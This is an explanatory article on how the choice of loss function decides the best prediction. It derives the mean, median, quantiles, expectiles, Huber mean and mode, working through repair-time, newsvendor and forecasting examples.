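# How the loss function determines the best prediction: mean, median, mode or full distribution

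## What makes a prediction optimal?

A loss function assigns a number to each pair of prediction and outcome, measuring how bad the prediction was. Statisticians, economists and machine-learning researchers use loss functions both to grade past predictions and to choose new ones. When the outcome is uncertain, the best prediction is the one with the smallest expected loss. That prediction depends on the loss function, so two forecasters who agree on every probability can give different answers and both be right if their loss functions differ. The theory behind this is statistical decision theory, which the statistician Abraham Wald put into its modern form around the time of the Second World War.

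### The expected-loss rule

Suppose the owner of a broken machine takes it to a workshop. The repair may take 0, 1 or 2 days, or 10 days if the workshop has to order a part. The owner gives these cases the probabilities 0.40, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.30. The number of days is the *outcome*, written Y. The four probabilities make up the owner's *predictive distribution*, which are the probabilities that a forecaster assigns to the possible values of an outcome, given everything the forecaster knows.

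The *loss* L(r, y) is a number for how bad the report r is when the outcome turns out to be y. Smaller is better. (Economists usually maximise utility instead, and a minus sign turns one into the other.) Nobody knows y when the report is due, so nobody can minimise the loss itself, but the forecaster can minimise its average. The *expected loss* of a report takes the loss at each possible outcome, weights it by the probability of that outcome, and adds up the results:

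E[L(r, Y)] = Σ p(y) L(r, y), with the sum running over all possible values y.

For a continuous quantity an integral replaces the sum. The *Bayes-optimal prediction* is the report with the smallest expected loss:

r* = arg min E[L(r, Y)], where "arg min" means the value of r at which the expectation is lowest.

Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, calls r* the Bayes act or Bayes rule. He adds that a Bayes act need not exist or be unique, although in most practical cases one exists and is often unique.

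The act r need not be a guess at Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. The acts are taking it and leaving it, the states are rain and no rain, and each combination leaves the person wet, dry, or dry but encumbered. Philosophers call these results "outcomes", while what a forecaster calls the outcome is their "state". A prediction is an act of naming something. In a point forecast, the forecaster names a single possible value. The forecaster can also name a whole distribution. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) describes a game in which a player quotes a distribution, then learns the value and receives a penalty that depends on both.

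The rule is easiest to see in a decision that isn't a forecast. Suppose a machine is being repaired, and each day without it costs the owner one unit. Hiring a replacement costs a flat 3 units, however long the repair lasts, and the owner has to hire it now or do without.

| Repair time in days | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Loss if the owner waits | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
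| Loss if the owner hires | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The expected loss of waiting is 0.40 × 0 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.30 × 10 = 3.45 units. Hiring costs 3, so the owner should hire. If hiring cost 4, the owner should wait, and if it cost 3.45, the two choices would have the same expected loss.

Hiring at 3 will look like a mistake with probability 0.70, because the repair will be over within two days and waiting would have been cheaper. The rule does not pick the act that is most likely to turn out best. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a starker example, in which the optimal predictor predicts cancer for a patient with only a 10% chance of having it, because missing a cancer is so much worse than raising a false alarm.

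Averaging the loss is itself a choice, and other rules give other answers. Gutmann's *Decision making under uncertainty* (2025) compares the expected-loss rule with minimax, which picks the act whose worst possible loss is smallest. Minimax needs no probabilities, which makes it useful against an adversary, but it is often too pessimistic. The worst possible loss from waiting is 10 units, so a minimax owner would hire at any price below 10, even if the chance of a long repair were one in a million. An owner who minimised the median loss would refuse to hire at 3, because the median loss from waiting is 1. Carnegie Mellon University's lecture notes *Predictions and Decision Theory* (2022) defend the average on "actuarial" grounds, because it suits rules applied across a large population. The average also follows from certain axioms of rational preference, though according to the notes some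 of these are hard to accept. An owner whom ten idle days would bankrupt can still use the average, but for that owner the table's entry for ten days of waiting should be much larger than 10.

As Gneiting points out, the best report stays the same if one multiplies the loss by a positive constant or adds a term that depends only on the outcome. Multiplying by a constant only changes the units, for instance from euros to cents. Adding a term that depends only on the outcome changes the expected loss of every report by the same amount, so their order stays the same. In the repair example, subtracting the loss of the act that is best in hindsight from each column of the table (0, 1, 2 and 3 units) leaves the regret. Hiring then has an expected loss of 1.65 and waiting 2.10, so hiring is still better by 0.45, as before. Multiplying the loss by a factor that varies with the outcome can change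 the best report, because it amounts to reweighting the probabilities.

### Predictions from inputs

Forecasters usually know something about the case in hand, such as a patient's test result or the pixels of an image. Call this input x. A predictor is then a function f that turns each input into a report, and the Bayes-optimal predictor applies the expected-loss rule separately at each input, with the distribution of Y given x:

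f*(x) = arg min E[L(r, Y) | X = x], where the minimum is again over r.

The predictor f*, which minimises the expected loss at each input, also minimises the overall expected loss. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (Younes, 2025) and the Carnegie Mellon University notes both give the proof. Let f be any other predictor. At every x, the expected loss of f(x) is at least that of f*(x), because f*(x) is by definition the minimiser there. A predictor's overall expected loss is the average of these conditional losses over the inputs, so the overall loss of f is also at least that of f*. The argument assumes that the forecaster can choose the prediction at one input without regard to the others. A forecaster who has to use a straight line, for example, cannot do this.

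Gutmann describes a medical case in which a test result reverses the best decision. A 70-year-old man has a prior probability of 5/45, about 0.11, of mild cognitive impairment. He can follow a programme of cognitive training and changed habits, or do nothing. Gutmann measures the losses in quality-adjusted life years, where 1 is a year in perfect health. Unmanaged impairment causes a loss of 0.038 over the year. The programme removes a quarter of that loss, but its time and trouble count as a loss of 0.002. At the prior probability, the expected loss is about 0.005 if he acts and 0.004 if he does nothing, so he should do nothing. An online test then raises the probability to 2/3. The expected loss is now about 0.021 if he acts and 0.025 if he does nothing, so he should act. The losses assigned to impairment and the programme are the same in both calculations. Acting becomes the better choice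 above a probability of roughly 0.21, where the expected reduction in harm equals the loss from the programme itself.

Even the best predictor makes losses. Its expected loss is called the *Bayes risk*, and only better inputs can lower it. Suppose the workshop checks its shelves before the owner has to decide, and the 10-day repairs are exactly those for which the part is missing. If the part is in stock, the average wait is 0.45/0.70, or about 0.64 days, so the owner waits; if it is missing, the owner hires. The expected loss falls from 3 units to 0.45 + 0.90 = 1.35, so the check is worth up to 1.65 units to the owner. In terms of regret, the Bayes risk falls from 1.65 to zero, because the check provides all the information needed to choose between hiring and waiting. If the owner had to predict the number of days instead, finding the part in stock would still leave 0, 1 and 2 days possible,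 so the Bayes risk of that prediction would stay above zero.

*DEUP* (2021), a paper on estimating a model's uncertainty, considers the remaining loss separately for each input, because the outcome is nearly certain for some inputs and highly uncertain for others. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) treats the smallest achievable expected loss as the measure of uncertainty. This measure is the variance under squared loss and the entropy under log loss, so choosing a loss also determines how uncertainty is measured.

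### Uncertainty about a parameter and about the next outcome

A forecaster can be unsure about a parameter or about the next outcome, and much confusion about predictions comes from mixing up the two. A parameter is a fixed property of the process, like the long-run average repair time, while the next outcome is a single event. In the Carnegie Mellon University notes, saying that the next roll of three dice will be 18 is a prediction, while saying that the variance of such rolls is 8.75 is an inference about a parameter.

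More data reduce uncertainty about a parameter but not the randomness of the next outcome. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates this with a coin. An observer becomes more certain of the coin's bias as tosses accumulate, but if the coin is fair, the chance of heads on the next toss stays at 50%. Going from 10 observations to 1,000 shrinks the uncertainty about a parameter tenfold, and the next 1,000 shrink it only by a further factor of 1.41. In the repair example, estimating the average of 3.45 days from 100 similar repairs would give a standard error (the typical size of the estimation error) of about 0.43 days, and using 10,000 repairs would reduce it to 0.04. The next repair would still take anything from no time to ten days, though never exactly 3.45 days.

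Experts, too, can mistake a narrow band around an average for a narrow range of patient outcomes. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, by Zhang, Heck and colleagues, reports three randomized experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Participants saw the same findings in graphics that showed the precision of the estimate, the spread of individual outcomes, or both. Showing only the precision, as is usual, could lead participants to overestimate treatment effects substantially.

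A forecaster needs the distribution of the next outcome, Y, and can account for doubt about its parameters by averaging. In the Bayesian approach, which *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) follows, the forecaster treats the parameter as random, works out the distribution of Y under each of its possible values, and averages these distributions with weights that reflect the data so far. Two different states of knowledge can give the same average. One owner puts the chance of a 10-day repair at 0.30 because long records show that share. Another has no records and thinks the workshop is equally likely to keep good stocks, with a chance of 0.10, or poor ones, with a chance of 0.50, which also averages to 0.30. If the two owners also agree about the shorter repairs, they should make the same decision today. But if the next repair takes ten days, the first owner stays at 0.30 and the second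 moves to about 0.43.

Researchers often call uncertainty about parameters "epistemic" and the spread of outcomes "aleatoric". Bickford Smith and colleagues show that each word refers to several incompatible quantities in the literature, so it is safer to name the specific unknown.

### Optimal by whose probabilities?

The expected-loss rule takes the predictive distribution as given. Bayes optimality is therefore subjective, as Bickford Smith and colleagues stress. A Bayes-optimal act is the best one given a person's beliefs, and it can do badly when those beliefs are wrong. Suppose the owner assigns the four repair times probabilities of 0.40, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.30, but their true frequencies are 0.50, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10. Hiring at 3 units is optimal under the owner's probabilities, but the true average wait is 1.6 days, so an owner who keeps hiring overpays by an average of 1.4 units per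 breakdown.

Machine-learning texts often use the same terms differently. Younes, for example, defines the Bayes predictor using the true distribution of Y given x, and remarks that it is therefore never available in practice. It serves as a benchmark that a forecaster can only approach through data, and under some conditions data is enough to get close. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* considers a forecaster who averages over many candidate environments, including the true one, and acts optimally according to that average. That forecaster's total loss is only slightly greater than that of someone who knew the truth, and the gap at each step shrinks towards zero. This guarantee does not cover a forecaster whose candidates all leave out the truth.

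The loss also has to come from outside decision theory, which gives no help in choosing it, a point made explicitly in the Carnegie Mellon University notes. People who request forecasts often don't state the loss. Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who observed that professional forecasters in surveys are asked for their "best prediction" without being told what "best" means, so some may report a mean, others a median or a mode. The differences can be large. From the owner's four probabilities, the best report of the repair time is 3.45 days if the loss is the square of the error, 1 day if it is the size of the error, 0 days if every wrong answer has the same loss, and 10 days if each day of underestimate counts nine times as much as a day of overestimate.

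## Why does squared loss give the mean and absolute loss the median?

A few lines are enough to prove that the mean minimizes expected squared loss and the median minimizes expected absolute loss. The proofs also show which other losses lead to the same predictions, and why a seemingly harmless change, such as expressing errors as percentages, can lead to very different ones.

### Squared loss and the mean

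Write μ for the mean of the outcome Y. The error of a report r splits into two parts, r − Y = (r − μ) + (μ − Y). Squaring this sum and averaging gives three terms, but the cross term, 2(r − μ)E[μ − Y], is zero because deviations from the mean average out to zero. What remains is

E[(r − Y)²] = Var(Y) + (r − μ)².

The forecaster can't control the variance, and the second term is zero only at r = μ. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2025) prove the result in much the same way in *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions*.

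The expected squared loss of reporting the mean, 3.45 days, is the variance of the repair time, 18.85. Reporting the median, 1 day, raises the expected loss by 2.45² to 24.85. Reporting 0 days raises it to 30.75, of which 30 comes from the 10-day repairs, which have a probability of 0.30 and a squared error of 100. These large squared errors pull the best report well above 2 days, although 70% of repairs take no longer than that. No repair ever takes 3.45 days, so the report is certain to be wrong, but squared loss has no special reward for being exactly right.

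When the outcome can only be 0 or 1, its mean is the probability of a 1. Let Y be 1 if the repair takes ten days and 0 if it doesn't. The mean of Y is 0.30, so a forecaster who minimises expected squared loss (here called the Brier score) reports 0.30. Absolute loss works badly here because its expected value for a report r between 0 and 1 is 0.70r + 0.30(1 − r), or 0.30 + 0.40r, which is smallest at r = 0. A forecaster graded by absolute error therefore does best to round probabilities below one half to 0 and those above it to 1.

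### Other losses that give the mean

Statisticians call a loss *consistent* for the mean if reporting the mean minimises its expected value, and *strictly consistent* if no other report does as well. Squared loss is one of a large family with this property. To build a member of the family, take any convex function φ, meaning a curve that never falls below any of its tangent lines. Draw the tangent at the report r, and let the loss be the gap between curve and tangent at the outcome y:

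L(r, y) = φ(y) − φ(r) − φ′(r)(y − r).

These are the Bregman losses, named after the mathematician Lev Bregman. Choosing φ(t) = t² gives squared loss. To see that every one of them gives the mean, average over Y. The outcome enters the last term only linearly, so the average is

E[L(r, Y)] = E[φ(Y)] − φ(r) − φ′(r)(μ − r).

At r = μ this equals E[φ(Y)] − φ(μ). Reporting r instead of μ adds φ(μ) − φ(r) − φ′(r)(μ − r), which is L(r, μ). This extra loss is never negative, because the curve never falls below its tangent, and if φ is strictly convex it is zero only at r = μ. Squared loss split in the same way, into an unavoidable part and a penalty for missing the mean. *Bias-variance decompositions* (2025) shows that, among continuous losses that are zero only for a correct prediction, only Bregman losses and those that become Bregman losses after a change of scale separate cleanly into bias and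 variance.

A Bregman loss can penalize reports that are too low more than reports that are too high and still give the mean. With φ(t) = −log t, the loss is y/r − log(y/r) − 1, which depends only on the ratio of the outcome y to the report r. Reporting half the eventual value gives a loss of 0.31, while reporting double gives 0.19. Financial econometricians call this loss QLIKE and regularly use it to evaluate forecasts of variance, according to *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026). A Bregman loss can also be less sensitive to large errors than squared loss. For rainfall, *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) derives such a loss by basing φ on the long-run distribution of rainfall amounts, and the best report is still the mean.

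In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage proved the converse, that only Bregman losses have this property. Gneiting sets out the theorem's conditions. The loss must be zero for a correct report and never negative. It must be continuous in the report, and its derivative with respect to the report must be continuous except possibly where report and outcome are equal. The mean must be a best report for every distribution confined to a bounded part of the range of outcomes. This last condition matters because absolute loss also gives the mean if one considers only symmetric distributions, whose mean and median are the same.

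The core of the proof uses an outcome with just two possible values, a with probability p and b with probability 1 − p. Write L′ for the slope of the loss as the report changes. At the mean, the expected slope has to be zero:

p L′(r, a) + (1 − p) L′(r, b) = 0.

By the definition of the mean, p(r − a) + (1 − p)(r − b) is zero at the same r. Both equations can hold only if L′(r, a)/(r − a) equals L′(r, b)/(r − b). Since a and b were arbitrary, this ratio depends only on r, so L′(r, y) = h(r)(r − y) for some function h. Integrating gives the Bregman form, with h as the second derivative of φ. Savage also showed that, apart from a constant multiplier, squared loss is the only member of the family that depends only on the error r − y.

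All these losses have the same best report, but they can rank two inferior reports differently. Suppose one forecaster says 1 day and another says 6. Under squared loss, the expected losses are 24.85 and 25.35, so 1 day is slightly better. Under the Bregman loss with φ(t) = t log t, they are 4.67 and 3.48, so 6 days is clearly better. Delong and Wüthrich (2026) point out in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* that rankings of predictors depend in general on the Bregman loss chosen.

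*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) explains why by breaking every Bregman loss down into simple investment decisions. The owner of the broken machine faces such a decision. Suppose the replacement costs θ units and the owner hires it whenever the forecast exceeds θ days. If θ lies between the forecast and the actual repair time y, the owner makes the wrong choice and ends up |y − θ| units worse off than with the right one. This difference is the owner's regret, and it is zero for any other θ. Every Bregman loss is a weighted sum of these regrets over all possible prices θ. Squared loss gives all prices the same weight, while the loss built from t log t gives the price θ a weight of 1/θ, so bad decisions about cheap replacements count for more. A forecast of 1 day leads to bad decisions at prices between 1 and 3.45, and a forecast of 6 days leads to bad decisions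 at prices between 3.45 and 6.

This breakdown also explains why the mean is the right number to report for the whole family. The owner should hire exactly when the expected wait exceeds the price, so knowing the mean is enough to make the best decision at any price, even one not known in advance.

### Absolute loss and the median

Under absolute loss, |r − y|, the best report follows from a balancing argument. Raise the report by a small amount d. The loss goes up by d for every outcome at or below the old report, and down by d for every outcome above the new one. The expected loss therefore changes by

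d × [P(Y ≤ r) − P(Y > r)],

provided that no possible outcome lies between the two reports. Raising the report pays as long as more than half of the probability is above it, and the forecaster should stop once at least half is at or below it. The stopping point is the median.

In the repair example, 0.40 of the probability is at 0 days and 0.60 is above, so increasing the report from 0 to 1 day lowers the expected absolute loss by 0.20 days. At 1 day, 0.55 of the probability is at or below the report and 0.45 is above, so increasing it to 2 days would raise the expected loss by 0.10 days. The best report is therefore 1 day, with an expected absolute loss of 3.25 days, compared with 3.45 at 0 days, 3.35 at 2 days and 3.93 at the mean.

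The median depends only on the probability on each side of it, not on the distances to the outcomes. If a missing part held up the repair for 100 days instead of 10, the mean would rise from 3.45 to 30.45 days, but the median would still be 1. There can also be more than one median. If a repair takes either 0 or 10 days with equal probability, every report from 0 to 10 has an expected absolute loss of 5 days, so all of them are medians.

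The median depends only on the order of the outcomes, so the same outcome remains the median when the scale is stretched or compressed. The loss |g(r) − g(y)| therefore gives the median for any strictly increasing function g. For example, absolute error in the logarithm of a positive quantity gives the same prediction as absolute error in the quantity itself. Under squared loss, changing the scale can change the prediction. Tyralis and Papacharalampous show that squared error on logarithms gives the geometric mean, exp(E[log Y]), which is below the ordinary mean whenever the outcome is uncertain.

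The difference matters to anyone who fits a model to the logarithm of sales and then converts the forecasts back. Suppose a shop sells 1 unit with probability 0.4 and 4 units with probability 0.6. Its mean sales are 2.8 units, its geometric mean is 2.30 and its median is 4. Only the means always add up to the expected total, which is 2,800 units for a thousand such shops. The geometric means add up to about 2,300, which is 18% too low, and the medians add up to 4,000.

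### Lopsided errors and quantiles

Absolute loss treats a day too many and a day too few as equally bad. Suppose instead that each day of underestimate is three times as bad for the owner as each day of overestimate, perhaps because customers complain about broken promises. Raising the report by d now adds d to the loss with probability P(Y ≤ r) and subtracts 3d with probability P(Y > r). This lowers the expected loss until P(Y ≤ r) is at least three times P(Y > r), which happens once P(Y ≤ r) is at least 0.75. The best report is therefore the 0.75 quantile. In this example P(Y ≤ 2) is only 0.70, so the best report is 10 days.

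| Report in days | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3.45 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected squared loss | 30.75 | 24.85 | 20.95 | 18.85 | 61.75 |
| Expected absolute loss | 3.45 | 3.25 | 3.35 | 3.93 | 6.55 |
| Expected loss if underestimates count triple | 10.35 | 8.95 | 8.15 | 7.86 | 6.55 |

The general form is the *pinball loss*, also known as quantile loss or the check function. For a number α between 0 and 1,

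L(r, y) = α(y − r) if y ≥ r, and (1 − α)(r − y) if y < r.

As the prediction r increases, the expected loss changes at the rate P(Y ≤ r) − α. The loss therefore falls until r reaches the α-quantile and rises after that. If each unit of underestimation adds c_u to the loss and each unit of overestimation adds c_o, then α = c_u/(c_u + c_o). When c_u and c_o are equal, α is 0.5 and the best prediction is the median.

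With only a few possible outcomes, the best prediction can jump from one outcome to another as the relative penalty for underestimates changes. In the repair example, the best prediction is 2 days until underestimates are penalized 7/3 times as heavily as overestimates, and 10 days above that ratio. At exactly that ratio, every prediction from 2 to 10 days ties, but no ratio makes 5 days better than both 2 and 10 days.

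Shops have used this result for decades to solve the newsvendor problem, in which a newspaper seller has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come. Buying too few loses sales, and buying too many wastes papers. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newsvendor Inventory Problem* describes a gift shop that orders dated Christmas ornaments in July. An ornament costs $55 and sells for $80 before Christmas and $40 afterwards. Ordering one too few loses $25 of profit and ordering one too many loses $15, so α is 25/(25 + 15), or 0.625. Demand will be 5, 6, 7 or 8 ornaments with probabilities of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.25. Six ornaments cover demand with probability 0.45 and seven with probability 0.75, so the shop should order seven, the smallest number whose probability reaches α. Its expected profit is then $149, compared with $142 for six and $144 for eight.

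If the shop knows something about the coming season, the same reasoning applies to the distribution of demand given that information. In a simple case from *A Conformal Approach to Feature-based Newsvendor under Model Misspecification* (2024), demand is a linear function of known features plus standard normal noise, and the best order is that function plus the α-quantile of the noise. Retailers who don't know the distribution can fit a model by minimising average pinball loss on past demand.

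Pinball loss requires records of demand, but a shop that sells out records only its sales, not how many more customers would have bought. *Optimal Feature-Based Newsvendor Policies under Censored Demand* (2026) points out that pinball loss then no longer leads to the right order, even with unlimited data, and proposes a different loss that uses only recorded sales and past order quantities. If the gift shop had always stocked six ornaments, its records would show sales of five or six, and no quantile of those records could reach seven.

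Ehm and colleagues also interpret quantiles through decisions, in this case bets with fixed stakes. Suppose the owner can pay 1 unit for a ticket that returns 4 units if the repair takes more than θ days. The ticket is worth buying if the probability of that is above 1/4, which is true when θ is below the 0.75 quantile. The repair has a 0.30 probability of taking more than 2 days, so a ticket with θ = 2 has an expected gain of 0.30 × 4 − 1 = 0.20 units. The ticket pays the same amount whether the repair takes 3 days or 10, so the owner needs to know only the probability of exceeding the threshold. In the hiring decision, the saving grows with every extra day of repair, so the relevant number is the mean.

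### Expectiles and Huber loss

One can also make squared loss lopsided. If squared underestimates count τ and squared overestimates 1 − τ, the best report is the *τ-expectile*, which the economists Whitney Newey and James Powell introduced in 1987. It is the value r at which

τ E[max(Y − r, 0)] = (1 − τ) E[max(r − Y, 0)].

A quantile balances the probabilities of outcomes above and below it, while an expectile balances those probabilities multiplied by the outcomes' distances from it. The expectile at τ = 0.5 is the mean. At τ = 0.75, squared underestimates count three times as much as squared overestimates, and the expectile in the repair example is 5.91 days, compared with 10 days for the 0.75 quantile.

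An expectile is always a single number and moves smoothly as the cost ratio changes, so it avoids the jump from 2 days to 10. But it is harder to interpret than a quantile. A customer can understand "three repairs in four take no longer than this", while 5.91 days has no similarly simple interpretation. Like means, expectiles also depend on how extreme the extreme outcomes are. They are the natural prediction for an investor who pays tax on profits at one rate and deducts losses at another, a case that Ehm and colleagues work out.

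*Huber loss*, named after the statistician Peter Huber, is a compromise between squared and absolute loss. It is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, with a tuning constant a that sets the boundary:

L(r, y) = ½(r − y)² if |r − y| ≤ a, and a|r − y| − ½a² otherwise.

Its best report is the *Huber mean*, the value at which the errors average to zero after every error larger than a is cut to a. With a = 3 days, the repair example gives 1.93 days. The ten-day repair pulls the report up only as strongly as a repair three days longer than the report would, so the result would still be 1.93 days if that repair took 100 days. The report is close to the median when a is very small and close to the mean when a is very large.

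*Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (Taggart, 2022) explains why Australia's Bureau of Meteorology adopted Huber loss for temperature forecasts. The bureau had never told its forecasters whether to report a mean, a median or something else, so a team there started from what the public seemed to mind. The team judged five errors of 1°C to be better than four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C. It also judged an error of 9°C followed by a perfect forecast to be better than errors of 8°C and 4°C, because errors of 8°C and 9°C annoy people about equally. Absolute loss ranks the first pair the wrong way round (an average loss of 1 against 0.8), and squared loss does the same to the second (40.5 against 40). Huber loss with a = 3°C ranks both pairs correctly.

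Huber loss requires an extra choice, since a has to be set in the units of the outcome and has no natural value. The Huber mean is also neither a mean nor a median, so it can't be added up across cases or read as the point the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. Like the mean, it has a family of consistent losses, and these can rank forecasts differently. For daily maximum temperatures in Sydney from July 2018 to June 2020, Taggart found that the meteorologists' forecasts were significantly better than the automated ones under ordinary Huber loss. Under another loss from the same family, the automated forecasts did better, though not significantly.

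### Weighted losses and percentage error

Forecasters often weight the loss so that some outcomes count for more than others. Gneiting proved a general theorem about what this does when the weight w(y) depends only on the outcome. The expected weighted loss is

E[w(Y) L(r, Y)] = Σ p(y) w(y) L(r, y).

Dividing by the constant E[w(Y)] leaves the best report unchanged and turns the products p(y)w(y) into probabilities that add up to 1. The forecaster is now minimising the original loss under these new probabilities, so the best report is the same feature of the reweighted distribution. Weighted squared loss gives the reweighted mean, E[Y w(Y)]/E[w(Y)], and weighted absolute loss gives the reweighted median. The theorem requires E[w(Y)] to be finite.

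The absolute percentage error, |r − y|/y, for a report r and an outcome y is absolute loss with a weight of 1/y, so the best report is the median after each probability is multiplied by 1/y and rescaled. Suppose a shop sells 1 unit with probability 0.4 and 4 units with probability 0.6. The ordinary median is 4. Multiplying each probability by 1/y gives 0.40 and 0.15, which rescale to 0.73 and 0.27. The median of the reweighted distribution is 1, so the best report is 1 unit, even though selling 4 is more likely. Reporting 1 gives an error of 75% when sales are 4, for an average of 45%. Reporting 4 gives an error of 300% when sales are 1, for an average of 120%.

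Percentage error favors low forecasts because a forecast that is too low can never be off by more than 100%, while one that is too high can be off by any amount. *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* (2021) notes that the best forecast under percentage error is never above the median and is sometimes far below it. The gap can be large for quantities such as sales and incomes, which often roughly follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithm is normal. If the logarithm has mean m and variance v, the median is exp(m) and the mean is exp(m + v/2). The best forecast under percentage error is exp(m − v), which *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting* (2020) identifies as the mode. With m = 0 and v = 1, the mean is 1.65, the median is 1 and the best forecast under percentage error is 0.37.

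The percentage error is undefined when the outcome is zero, so the owner could not use it for repairs that may take no time. *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* uses a variant that handles zeros, but the best prediction under that variant is even lower, and is often zero when low values are very likely.

Percentage errors remain popular because they put large and small quantities on a common scale. In three surveys of businesses between 1995 and 2007 that Gneiting collected, 44% to 52% of respondents used them, far more than used squared error. Gneiting advises businesses to reconsider because the measure favours severe underforecasts. In his simulation, a forecaster who always predicted a value near zero scored best on it.

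Fitting a model by minimising percentage error builds the same bias into its forecasts, because it is equivalent to weighted absolute-error regression, as *Using the Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models* (2015) shows. In electricity forecasting, where percentage error is the most common measure, *N-BEATS neural network for mid-term electricity load forecasting* (2020) proposes correcting the bias by combining percentage error with pinball loss and tuning the quantile level τ on held-out data. By Gneiting's theorem, this gives the τ-quantile of the reweighted distribution. For the shop with sales of 1 or 4, the forecast would return to 4 only if τ were above 0.73. The right τ depends on the shape of the distribution, so no single value can undo the reweighting for every series. A forecaster who wants the median can get it more simply by minimising absolute error on the logarithms,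 which also treats errors as proportions.

The theorem does not cover weights that depend on the forecast, which are riskier because the forecaster can influence them. For example, dividing the squared error by the square of the forecast r gives a relative error. The expected loss is then 1 − 2μ/r + E[Y²]/r², and the best forecast is E[Y²]/μ. In the repair example that is 30.75/3.45, or 8.91 days, more than twice the mean, because dividing by a larger forecast makes the same error count for less. Delong and Wüthrich prove more generally that weighting a Bregman loss by a function of the forecast can lead to misleading forecasts. They find such weights in some accuracy measures popular with insurers, including the Gini score.

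### When the answers coincide

For many distributions, squared and absolute loss give the same best prediction. If a distribution is symmetric and has a finite mean, the mean is also a median, and if it has a single peak too, the peak is in the same place. Gneiting cites a 1969 theorem by the economist Clive Granger that covers many losses: the centre of a continuous, symmetric, single-peaked density is a best prediction under any loss that depends only on the size of the error and never falls as the error grows. If the loss is also convex, the density doesn't need a single peak.

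Even when the distribution is symmetric, a lopsided loss can move the best prediction away from the centre. In another example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a shoe company expects normally distributed demand with a mean of 500 pairs and a standard deviation of 100. A missing pair costs it $20 and a surplus pair $10, so it should order the 2/3 quantile, roughly 540 pairs, even though the mean, median and mode are all 500. If a symmetric distribution has two peaks, its centre may describe any actual outcome poorly. For a repair that takes 0 or 10 days with equal probability, the best prediction under squared loss is 5 days. Similarly, a network trained on squared loss can produce a blurred image by averaging several sharp ones.

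Skewed distributions separate the mean from the median, but only up to a point. With m for the median,

|μ − m| ≤ E|Y − m| ≤ E|Y − μ| ≤ standard deviation.

The first step holds because the absolute value of an average can't exceed the average of the absolute values, and the second because the median minimises expected absolute loss. The third holds because the mean of a squared quantity is at least the square of its mean. For the repair time, the four numbers are 2.45, 3.25, 3.93 and 4.34 days. The mean and the median can therefore never be more than one standard deviation apart, but this still allows a wide gap when rare, extreme outcomes make the standard deviation very large.

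The median's insensitivity to extreme values is useful when those values are errors. If a clerk typed 1,000 days instead of 10 in one of a hundred repair records, the average would rise by 9.9 days and the median would not change. But the ten-day repairs in the example are real and expensive, and an owner who went by the median would wrongly turn down the replacement at 3 units.

With very heavy tails, some of the expectations in these derivations are infinite. Suppose the probability that Y exceeds t is 1/t² for t above 1. The median is 1.41 and the mean is 2, but the variance is infinite, so every report has infinite expected squared loss and squared loss can't single out the mean. For this reason, *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) requires a finite second moment, E[Y²], for squared loss to be strictly consistent for the mean, and a finite mean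 for pinball loss to be strictly consistent for a quantile.

When the expected loss is infinite, subtracting a term that does not depend on the forecast r often fixes the problem. For squared loss, subtracting y², where y is the outcome, leaves r² − 2ry. Its expected value is finite whenever the mean μ is, and is smallest at r = μ. For the median, one can subtract |y| from |r − y|. The result always lies between −|r| and |r|, so its expected value is always finite.

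If a quantity exceeds t with probability 1/t, its mean is infinite and no loss function can recover it, but its median is still 2. As records of the quantity accumulate, their median settles near 2, while their average tends to keep climbing. *Survey of Data-driven Newsvendor* (2024) excludes such cases because every order would have an infinite expected loss.

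## When does zero-one loss give the mode?

Zero-one loss is 0 if the report equals the outcome and 1 otherwise, so it penalizes small and large errors equally. If the outcome comes from a list of possible values, the best report under this loss is the most probable value, the mode. If the outcome is a continuous quantity, such as an exact waiting time, every report has the same expected zero-one loss, and no other loss gives the mode for every density.

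### Outcomes from a list

A report r has a loss of 1 at every outcome except r itself. Its expected loss is therefore the total probability of all the other outcomes:

E[L(r, Y)] = 1 − P(Y = r).

The most probable value has the smallest expected loss. In the repair example, that value is 0 days, which will be wrong 60% of the time. Reporting 10 days would be wrong 70% of the time, and reporting 1 day would be wrong 85% of the time, as would reporting 2 days.

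*Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* (2025) states the result for distributions over any finite set of values, which need not be numbers. For example, blood groups have a mode but no mean or median. If two values tie for the highest probability, either is a best prediction.

Under zero-one loss, the best answer can depend on how the question divides up the possibilities. An owner who has to name the number of days should say 0. But if the question is whether the repair will take any time, the best answer is yes, which has a probability of 0.60. The two answers contradict each other, even though both come from the same four probabilities.

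### Unequal costs

Zero-one loss treats all mistakes as equally bad. Gneiting (2018), in *When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?*, proves that under any other loss function, the most probable class is sometimes not the best report. The proof assumes that a wrong report never has a lower loss than the right one and sometimes has a higher loss. Loss functions count as the same if they differ only by a positive factor or by amounts that depend only on the outcome, because these differences never change the best report.

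With two classes, we can scale the loss table so that the losses for the two possible mistakes average 1. Let c be the loss for wrongly reporting class 1, and 2 − c the loss for wrongly reporting class 2. If class 1 has probability p, reporting it has an expected loss of c(1 − p), and reporting class 2 has an expected loss of (2 − c)p. Class 1 is at least as good a report when p is at least c/2. This threshold is one half only if c is 1, which is zero-one loss.

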